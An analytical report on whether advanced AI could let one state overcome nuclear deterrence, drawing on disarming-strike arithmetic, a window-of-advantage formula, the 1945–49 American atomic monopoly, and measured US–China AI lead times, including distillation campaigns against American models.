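# Military advantage from advanced AI and the stability of nuclear deterrence

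## What a decisive advantage means and how nuclear retaliation limits it

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all its rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. For most of the nuclear age, no state could expect to gain one, because a rival with nuclear weapons could deter conquest by threatening to retaliate. Some people who build advanced AI think it may change this. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel that he expects one or a few critical moments, or "some critical window", in which AI gives one country or coalition a large security advantage before others reach the same point. His example was the nuclear deterrent, whose stability people have taken for granted. He does not know whether it will last in a world of powerful AI.

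Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the stakes are too high to count on the nuclear deterrent, because powerful AI might find ways to detect and strike missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that watch for launches. He presents these as possibilities, without an engineering estimate for any of them. He also told Patel that the other side is always catching up and that there are extreme actions a leading state will not take, so he expects a negotiation over the world order that follows. This claim about bargaining power is much weaker than a claim about world domination.

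Others have made the stronger claim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at almost all cognitive work) will give a decisive economic and military advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of views the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, once AI systems can do AI research, the leader's gap over its rivals widens by itself, and the leader can then use the same research capacity to develop weapons. The paper quotes Aschenbrenner as saying that a lead of mere months could be enough, and that the advantage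 would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents".

Jim Mitre of the research institute RAND presented a more cautious version of this claim to the US Senate in March 2025. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, he said that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work), might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon". His example was a system so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in enemy networks that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike".

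*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" lets a state project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays in place. The paper's examples are cyberweapons against critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices and next-generation drones. A cyber or electromagnetic-pulse attack could black out a country and still leave its submarines at sea with missiles on board. A "strategic monopoly" upends the nuclear balance itself, for example by making submarines unable to hide or by building a missile shield that removes a rival's ability to strike back. Only the monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to threaten to sabotage an AI project before it gets that far.

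### How retaliation limits a stronger state

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack. It depends on how much of the force would survive, and states protect theirs in different ways. The United States spreads its weapons across missile silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. If both sides have second-strike capability, there is first-strike stability, meaning that neither gains by striking first, even in a crisis, because retaliation would ruin the attacker.

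Luisa Rodriguez's interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026) covers how nuclear retaliation limits the political leverage a country gains from greater wealth and arms. Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, follows the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, who held that disputes between nuclear states depend less on wealth and arms than on which side will run the greater risk of escalation. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on matters that Moscow cares enough about. The United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and have not been able to do much with it. An AI boom that multiplied the leading country's output would face the same limit.

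These cases are good evidence that wealth alone does not dissolve deterrence. They are silent on an attacker that can find the missiles.

The threat of nuclear retaliation also does not protect all of a state's interests. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. The invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States, so a nuclear threat over it would not have been credible. A state with a lead in AGI could therefore expect to win proxy wars. If the United States lost the AGI race, they argue, it could still defend its own territory but would lose the power to police the globe. They doubt, for example, that it could credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea.

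Amodei raises two cases in which nuclear deterrence might fail. In one, an attacker threatens to conquer a nuclear-armed country with a drone swarm, and calls the country's bluff on nuclear retaliation because a swarm is less severe than a nuclear attack. In the other, the attacker takes over gradually through surveillance and propaganda, and there is never a clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate. The drone case seems weaker, because a nuclear threat is most believable when the homeland is invaded. The gradual takeover is harder to rebut. Almost the only counterargument is Winter-Levy's general point that sanctions, information operations and cyberattacks have a very mixed record of coercing nuclear-armed states.

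### Three ways to defeat retaliation

Lalwani divides the attacker's options into three:

- destroy the rival's weapons before it can use them, which is a disarming first strike (strategists call a complete one "splendid");
- disable the nuclear command system, that is, the sensors, command posts and communications through which leaders detect an attack and order nuclear use;
- intercept the missiles that the rival launches in reply.

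An attacker can combine these methods. A cyberattack on the command system may only delay a response, but that gives the attacker more time to hunt for launchers. Missile defenses that couldn't stop a full salvo might stop the smaller one that the surviving launchers could fire.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case that AI could bring all this within reach, and it also gives the longest list of requirements. The attacker must meet all six at once. It must prevent launch on warning, the practice of launching retaliation on sensor evidence before any warhead lands. It must find and sink the submarines, find and destroy the mobile launchers, hit every silo almost directly, and stop any missiles that remain. Its leaders must also overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

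### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A simple calculation shows why the attacker's task is so demanding. Suppose a rival has 300 launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, three launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. To be 95 percent confident that none survives, the attacker needs a success rate *p* of about 99.98 percent per launcher, so that *p*³⁰⁰ = 0.95.

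| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | practically zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.983% | 0.05 | 95% |

The step from 99 to 99.98 percent sounds small. It means reducing the failure rate from one in 100 to roughly one in 5,800.

Missile defence eases the requirement. If interceptors stop 80 percent of the surviving missiles, and every missile carries a single warhead and no decoys, then each launcher has a 0.2 percent chance (0.01 × 0.2) of getting a warhead through. The chance that nothing gets through rises from 5 to about 55 percent. Even under these assumptions, which favour the attacker, there is still about a 45 percent chance that at least one warhead gets through and could destroy a city.

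The most important assumption is that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', but real failures would often have a common cause. One type of decoy could fool the software that identifies launchers wherever it is used, or a hidden tunnel could shelter a whole regiment. Such correlation makes a strike more likely to destroy every launcher, but leaves more survivors on average when it fails. Suppose the 300 launchers fall into 15 groups of 20, and each group has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed as a whole and otherwise survives intact. The average number of survivors is still 3, but the chance of destroying every launcher rises to 0.99¹⁵, or 86 percent, and when the strike fails, at least 20 launchers survive. If a single cause determined the fate of all 300, the attacker would have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all and a 1 percent chance of destroying none.

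The risk of deception also limits what better weapons can achieve. If there is a 10 percent chance that an undetected deception has made the attacker's whole picture of the enemy force wrong, no improvement in accuracy can raise its confidence above 90 percent. The attacker also has no good way to measure that 10 percent. As Winter-Levy notes, nobody can rehearse a strike on every submarine, or test malware on a rival's real command network without appearing to begin the war.

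### How many survivors deter

At 99 percent per launcher, the attacker faces three survivors on average instead of 300. Specialists disagree about what that difference is worth.

According to Winter-Levy, most academics hold to mutual assured destruction. They argue that destroying 90 percent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would achieve nothing meaningful, because the remaining 10 percent would devastate the United States, and that trying to acquire such a capability is itself dangerous. The US government has long had the opposing policy of damage limitation, which means destroying as much of a rival's nuclear force as possible even if some of it survives. Supporters of this policy see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also argue that if a rival believes the United States could limit the damage, American threats to escalate become more credible, which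 may help deterrence.

Winter-Levy thinks no technical fact can settle how much damage is unacceptable, since that depends on the stakes and on the leaders. That seems right, though the type of weapon narrows the disagreement. If three trucks with one warhead each survive an attack, planners can disagree about whether the catastrophe they could cause is acceptable. But a single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so limiting the damage to a few cities requires a nearly perfect search when the other state has submarines at sea.

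An AI capability can therefore change a crisis even if it is far from decisive. If a system raised an attacker's chance of destroying each of 300 launchers from 90 to 99 percent, the average number surviving would fall from 30 to 3. An adviser who believed in assured destruction would consider this pointless, while one who believed in damage limitation would consider it a major gain. The rival could not know which of them would be advising the president, so it would have to plan for the adviser who believed in damage limitation.

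Such worries predate current AI systems. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars of the nuclear era warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and they repeated the claim in 2023.

### Why deterrence probably holds, and what could open a window

Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect deterrence to survive, though with wide uncertainty. They argue mainly that the threatened state will respond and can do so cheaply. It can cover roads with netting, build decoys, play recordings of submarines underwater or drive its trucks faster. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Because the attacker needs near-certainty about every silo, truck and submarine at once, the defender only has to create enough doubt.

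One side could still gain a window, a period in which it has a usable military capability that its rival can neither match nor counter, because states sometimes adapt late. The Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter between the 1960s and the 1980s, and the US Navy tracked them better than most people realise, though never well enough for a disarming strike. AI that went from below human level to far above it within weeks or months would make late adaptation more likely, and Lalwani says this case could change the calculation.

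Pimpale replies that the six requirements have protected deterrence because they were too expensive to meet, not because they were physically impossible. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by an order of magnitude. The leader could then afford vast numbers of satellites, undersea drones and interceptors, while the laggard still paid the old price for each new silo. Decoys and dispersal would still work for a time, but the laggard would run out of money before the leader did.

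The estimate of a tenfold cost reduction is the weak point. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration. If AI made both free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of about two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require AI to remove most of the cost of production and purchased parts. Pimpale argues for this with the example of a star tracker, the device a satellite uses to find its orientation, which can sell for over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand. But a star tracker is only one component, and much of production is physical work.

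Amodei disputes the other half of the case, the claim that countermeasures are cheap. He believes that only comparably powerful AI will make it possible to defend against drones or cyberattacks. This is plausible for cyberdefence, but much less so for a net over a road or a truck that looks like a missile launcher. Edward Geist, a RAND scholar, goes further and argues that AI may help the side that hides. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with that of Hendrycks and his co-authors, who fear that AI will erode deterrence. Geist expects AI to preserve deterrence by acting as a "fog of war machine" that improves military deception. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow the same phrase for a possible superweapon. Deception could also help an attacker, but almost any confusion helps the defender, because a disarming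 strike requires clear information about its targets.

Political leaders may also be unwilling to act on a decisive advantage. Lalwani asks her listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and questions whether he would believe it and stake the country on it. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to attack the Soviet Union, which Winter-Levy attributes partly to what leaders thought the public would tolerate. It also did not win the wars in Vietnam or against the Taliban, despite its technological supremacy. Political restraint is real but hard to count on, because it depends on who governs.

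A state that fears for its command system may give lower-ranking officers the authority to launch, or reduce its communications to prevent interception. Both steps make an accident more likely, even if the defence succeeds. *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2026) similarly concludes that AI does not dismantle deterrence, but shortens decision time in a crisis and makes strikes on nuclear forces more appealing. Second-strike capability may therefore survive while first-strike stability gets worse. Pimpale expects some of these effects to begin before the leader in AI has finished building anything, since rivals will react to what they believe is coming.

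### A test for windows

These disagreements rest on a comparison that Winter-Levy states plainly, between how fast AI progress turns into military advantage, in calendar time, and how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, the leading state has a period in which to use it before its rivals adapt. He adds that the kind of capability matters, because rivals may not see better software for processing intelligence that a state already collects, but they would see sensors across the ocean or a new missile shield.

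The test below puts this comparison into a sum. It is this report's own device, and the numbers in it are illustrations, not estimates. Count in months from the day the leader has the AI:

**Window = min(rival's AI lag + rival's conversion time, time to notice + adaptation time) − leader's conversion time**

The AI lag is the time until the rival has an equally good AI system. Conversion time is the time from having an AI system to having a working military capability built with it. Adaptation time is the time a threatened state needs to field a counter once it notices the new capability. The first sum inside the brackets gives the month in which the rival matches the leader's capability, and the second gives the month in which the rival can counter it. The window closes at the earlier of the two, and the earliest it could have opened is the end of the leader's conversion time. If the result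 is zero or negative, there was no window.

For a software capability, such as a tool for breaking into military networks, the leader might need 1 month to turn its AI into a working tool. The rival is 4 months behind and would also need 1 month, so it would have its own tool after 5 months. But it notices after 1 month and needs 2 more to patch its systems, so it would finish patching after 3 months. The leader's window is therefore min(4 + 1, 1 + 2) − 1 = 2 months.

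Suppose a satellite network for tracking mobile launchers takes either side 96 months to build. The rival is 12 months behind in AI, notices the programme after 12 months, and needs another 48 months to disperse its forces and deploy decoys. The result is min(12 + 96, 12 + 48) − 96 = −36 months, which means the rival's counter is ready three years before the network is.

The disagreement is over the inputs. If Pimpale is right and cheap AI labour lets the leader finish in 36 months, with everything else unchanged, the satellite window goes from −36 months to 24. If Amodei is right that no counter works without comparable AI, the second sum no longer applies. The window then equals the rival's AI lag, 12 months for the satellites and 4 for the software, because both sides convert at the same speed. Secrecy has a similar effect. If the rival doesn't notice the software tool for a year, its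 quick patching doesn't help, and the window lasts the full 4 months until the rival has the tool itself.

A positive number is necessary for a decisive advantage but far from sufficient. The calculation assumes that the counter is fully effective and that the capability is usable from its first day. It also ignores what the capability can do. A tool that opens military networks for two months, for example, may still leave every submarine on patrol. To disarm a nuclear rival, the leader would need overlapping windows against the rival's submarines, land launchers and command system, and would have to recognise the overlap, trust it and decide to attack before any window closed.

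## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. No other state has held a weapon of this importance alone, so these four years are the closest historical parallel to a decisive AI lead. Sceptics point out that the monopoly did not give the United States control over Soviet policy. Others reply that the American arsenal was always too small to provide such control.

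### Bombs and bombers

In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) recounts his complaint that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. The country had 170 bombs in 1949, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), while Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives 235.

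| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

Most of the difference is probably due to when each source counted. From 1945 to 1949, each of Gartner's numbers falls between the department's numbers for that year and the next, as it would if the department counted at midyear and Gartner in December.

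Both counts overstate what the United States could have dropped at short notice, because it stored the bombs as parts and a trained team needed about two days to assemble one. The wartime teams had returned to civilian life, and the Army did not form a new unit until August 1947. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) adds that technical trouble threatened for a time to close at least part of the Hanford reactor, which made the plutonium. President Truman did not learn the true state of the stockpile until 1947, when he "looked grim and gray" at the news, according to someone who was in the room.

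Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry the plutonium bomb. At the start of 1948 the Air Force had 32 of them in working order, all in one group in New Mexico, and six crews qualified to fly atomic missions. Up to a fifth of the target cities were too far away for a B-29 crew to reach and return. By June 1950 the United States had more than 260 suitable aircraft and nearly 300 bombs, but much of that growth came in the last year of the monopoly or after it ended.

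### What the war plans expected

In July 1947 military planners proposed dropping 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities, including seven on Moscow. They expected to kill or injure about a million people and thought the Soviet Union might then sue for peace. They assumed 100 to 200 bombs were available, but the Department of Energy puts the 1947 stockpile at 13.

By January 1949 the plan, now called Trojan, had grown to 133 bombs on 70 cities. A committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon worked out what such an attack would achieve if every bomb reached its target. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), was the first systematic American attempt to estimate whether an atomic offensive would decide a war. The committee expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, kill as many as 2.7 million people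 and cause another 4 million casualties.

The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. It thought the bombing would confirm for most Soviet citizens what their government had told them about foreign powers, and would strengthen their will to fight. Fuel shortages would wear down the Soviet armed forces over time, but would not seriously impair their ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East.

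Even this estimate was optimistic about the bombers' accuracy, since it assumed that half the bombs would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. In January 1949 Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, had ordered his crews to simulate a night attack on an air base near Dayton, Ohio. The crews used maps from 1938, which were still better than their maps of the Soviet Union, and missed by an average of 10,000 feet.

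The historian David Holloway notes that the next emergency war plan, Offtackle, assumed that an atomic attack on 70 cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The planners kept the atomic offensive and raised the number of bombs, eventually to 292. Harmon and colleagues had recommended something similar because they considered the bomb the only way to do serious damage quickly.

### Why the lead did not become control

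The United States could overcome its shortage of bombs, crews and maps with time, but the Soviet army was a harder problem. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could mobilise 245 divisions, send 120 of them into Western Europe and overrun most of it in 45 days. The United States had demobilised so fast that by mid-1947 it had only one division in Europe. Under its early war plans, it would give up the continent as far as the Pyrenees and rely on bombers flying from Britain, the Middle East and Asia. The Soviet Union could therefore retaliate without atomic weapons, and a president who used the bomb to dictate terms to Moscow would have risked losing Western Europe, at least for some years.

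Truman was also reluctant to use the bomb. After a briefing on the war plan in May 1948, he asked for an alternative without atomic weapons, partly because the American people might not permit their use "for aggressive purposes". His defence secretary, James Forrestal, told the Joint Chiefs of Staff in July to ignore the request. In September the National Security Council agreed that the armed forces must plan to use atomic weapons, but it left the decision to the president. In Rodriguez's interview, Winter-Levy adds that American leaders did not want to start another war or to look like the aggressor in one.

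The importance of this restraint is hard to judge because Truman never had the option of a quick victory.

### The Baruch Plan and Berlin

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production. States that broke the rules would face penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to ban and destroy the weapons first and agree on controls later. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

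The atomic monopoly let the United States set the terms of the Baruch Plan, its 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy. It also gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse, because accepting would have frozen the Soviet programme while the Americans still had bombs.

The Berlin blockade came closer to testing whether the United States could use its atomic monopoly to coerce the Soviet Union. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the land and water routes into the western sectors of the city, so the monopoly had not deterred them from starting a crisis. Truman sent B-29s to Britain in July, but they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. An airlift kept the city supplied until Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949.

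The American bombers sent to Europe during the Berlin blockade may have helped restrain the Soviet Union, whose pilots harassed the airlift's transport aircraft but did not shoot them down. But Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war, and a Western counter-blockade was hurting the East German economy. American officials nevertheless concluded that their atomic diplomacy had worked, and this belief influenced their decisions in the Korean War.

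The clearest benefit of the monopoly was financial, because the threat of atomic bombing let the United States back its commitments in Europe with a small army. There is little evidence that Stalin planned an invasion, so it is unknown whether the monopoly also prevented one. It did not stop the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

### The preventive-war debate

American leaders knew that the monopoly would end, and some people wanted to attack the Soviet Union before then. In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, the historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread and influenced postwar planning. Leaders were often cryptic about it, because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell openly argued for threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.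 In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a public speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The administration disowned the speech.

Marc Trachtenberg, in his article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), showed that such thinking was surprisingly common in American political and military circles until about 1954. The title refers to the worry that the American lead lost value with every year of Soviet rearmament. Yet Trachtenberg also found that the United States acted more boldly several years into its lead than at the start. In 1950 and 1951, its leaders avoided a wider war over Korea partly because they thought their forces were not ready. They became more willing to threaten escalation around 1953, when the stockpile had passed 1,000 weapons and the Soviet Union had had the bomb for almost four years.

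NSC-68, the strategy paper officials drafted for Truman in April 1950, rejected preventive war on both moral and practical grounds. It held that an atomic attack alone would not make the Kremlin surrender and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. This practical argument resembled the conclusion Harmon's committee had reached a year earlier. Dwight Eisenhower's administration formally ruled out preventive war at the end of 1954.

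### The failed forecast of the Soviet bomb

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the scientists who oversaw American wartime research, made the best early forecast. In September 1944 they told the secretary of war that a nation with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought it might take the Soviet Union as long as 20 years. War planners in 1947 expected a Soviet bomb by 1952. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated both dates on 20 September, three weeks after the first Soviet test.

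Groves had counted on a Soviet shortage of uranium because the United States and Britain had bought much of the best ore they knew of. The Soviet Union got its ore from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia and from its own low-grade deposits.

American intelligence did much better at detecting the first Soviet atomic test than at predicting it. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute says that American and British weather aircraft, fitted with special paper filters, picked up radioactive particles in the days and weeks after the explosion. Some senior officials still doubted that the monopoly was over until further evidence persuaded them.

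Espionage partly explains how quickly the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet device was a close copy. Holloway estimated in his book *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that without this help the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. By that estimate, espionage shortened the American monopoly by perhaps two or three years. Most of the Soviet effort went into mines, reactors and plutonium plants, which were necessary even with a stolen design.

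### Applying the window test

For the atomic monopoly, the result of the window test depends on what counts as a usable capability. If a single bomb and an aircraft to carry it are enough, the United States had a usable capability 1 month after its first test in July 1945. The Soviet Union matched it about 49 months after that American test, if its first device counts despite being only a test. On this definition, the window lasted about 48 months.

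But American planners estimated that they needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, according to *American Diplomacy*. Both stockpile counts imply that the United States reached that number in early 1951, about 67 months after its first test. If the window closed when the Soviet test ended the monopoly, at 49 months, it closed about 18 months before the United States had enough bombs.

The Soviet test in Kazakhstan did not give the Soviet Union an arsenal to match the 400 American bombs. In mid-1950 it could strike the United States only with one-way bomber flights or by smuggling weapons into harbours on merchant ships, and it could not devastate many American cities until around the mid-1950s. By that measure, a window did open for a few years from about 1951, which fits the timing in Trachtenberg's account. But the Soviet army could threaten Western Europe throughout, and if that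 threat was a sufficient counter, there was never a window.

### What the monopoly proves about AI

Norris (2013) makes a broader version of the sceptics' argument in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The United States kept looking for security in technical superiority, from the hydrogen bomb to more accurate missiles, but the Soviet Union eventually matched each advance. American superiority, he writes, "could never be sustained or taken advantage of".

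In one respect, a country leading in AI would also be in a harder position than Truman was, because Russia and China already have nuclear weapons, whereas Stalin had none for most of his contest with Truman.

People who expect AI to give one country a decisive lead can fairly object that the United States could not have won a war with 13 atomic bombs, or even with 133, so its restraint is weak evidence of what a government would do if it could win. The early 1950s are better evidence, because the United States then had hundreds of bombs, and later more than a thousand, against a small Soviet force and still did not attack. But Western Europe remained exposed to Soviet attack, so American leaders never faced the choice they would have had if they could completely disarm the Soviet Union.

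They also reply that an AI lead might grow, whereas the atomic lead shrank. Building atomic bombs did not make it much easier to invent better ones, but AI systems that do AI research might keep increasing the leader's advantage. Software is also easy to copy, so producing a new cyberweapon would not require anything like the Hanford reactor. This difference is real but applies less to satellites, interceptors and undersea drones, which the leader would still have to manufacture.

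A growing lead may also fail to protect the country that holds it. The American stockpile rose from 170 weapons in 1949 to 2,422 in 1955, by the Department of Energy's count, when the Soviet Union had perhaps 200. The numerical gap had grown more than tenfold, but the United States was less safe from retaliation than in 1949. An AI lead would be decisive only if it grew in the particular capabilities that prevent retaliation.

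AI progress is also harder to observe than a nuclear test. According to the Modern War Institute essay, there will probably be no equivalent of the paper filters for superintelligence, and either side would be unlikely to know when its rival had crossed the threshold. Late detection would lengthen the leader's window, but the leader might not recognise its own advantage either. In the late 1940s the country with the lead debated preventive war, but uncertainty about AI could make the weaker side more dangerous too. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), warns that a state could attack because it believes a rival is about to gain a disarming capability, even if the belief is wrong.

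## How long AI leads have lasted, 2023 to 2026

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years. Since 2023 no AI model has stayed ahead of all others for a full year, and Chinese developers have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. These figures are based on the test scores of released models. To gain a military advantage from such a lead, a country would also need enough computing power to run many copies of the model, and armed forces that learn to use it before a rival's do.

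### How long one model stays on top

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standardised tests, into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then overtook it, the first of 17 models to take the lead up to June 2026. These 17 led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest of their leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

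These numbers make leads look somewhat shorter than they were. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even if it falls within the margin of error or the new leader comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, and OpenAI held the top for more than six months in all. No Chinese model took first place, so the seven-week figure reflects competition among American companies and is weak evidence of how far ahead the United States was.

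### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Most leading Chinese models have been open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

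That test is lenient, because an open-weight model passes if it beats the older leader in as few as 5 percent of statistical re-runs of the data. If Epoch requires the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) describes a British government analysis that found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

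Epoch AI counts a Chinese and an American model as equal if their scores are within one point. By this method, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2, almost exactly what Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier.

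Estimates of an AI lead can vary greatly with the choice of tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model was about two months behind the best American models. On the tests CAISI had committed to in advance, some of them unpublished, it was eight months behind. DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on a public mathematics contest, but on a private software test DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Across all of CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times those of DeepSeek's model.

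Private tests are the better guide here, since developers can tune a model to public ones. But the newsletter Interconnects objects that both CAISI and Epoch run models in simple, uniform set-ups, without the coding tools the models were trained to use. A model could therefore do better in practice than in either comparison.

Single releases have also prompted claims that the gap had nearly closed. In July 2026 Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI had "all but erased" the American lead. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a ranking in which Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then less than two months old. In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But a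 small percentage gap can still mean a lag of months. Qwen3.7-Max scored 5 percent below the leading model on Epoch's index and was about half a year behind.

By late November the reports had reversed, and Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on copying. An average over several years is more reliable than any of these estimates, because one strong release can shrink the gap for a few weeks.

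All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. American developers often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason, though the two-month figure is the writer's personal estimate.

### How followers catch up

The cost of building a model of a given quality keeps falling, which helps followers even if their budgets don't grow. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei estimated that it falls roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing budget could match the leader's current model in two years. If its budget also tripled every year, it could do so in about 13 months.

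The think tank IFP reached the same figure from how capability has grown with computing power. It estimates, as ChinaTalk reports, that the top American developers have about 16 times the computing power of their Chinese counterparts, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The measured lead is about half as long. IFP attributes the difference of six and a half months to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

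The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that a developer using this technique prompts an existing model many times and trains a new one on the answers. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that companies do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. But Anthropic has also found large campaigns against its Claude models. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies. One of them, MiniMax, accounted for over 13 million exchanges and mainly targeted Claude's ability to carry out many-step coding tasks by itself. ChinaTalk describes a later campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges.

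How much this copying matters is uncertain. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a new model its starting point. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers and learns from its successes. Chinese companies could also pay local experts to write the training data, and probably copy because it is cheaper. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that the value of copying keeps changing, because a skill is most worth copying while only one model has it. If Beren is right, a complete block on distillation would lengthen the American lead by less than IFP's figure of six and a half months.

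American companies have begun trying to block distillation of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and screen for suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Coding is particularly hard to protect because customers need to see the code and the model's actions. A follower can train on both and run the code to check whether it works.

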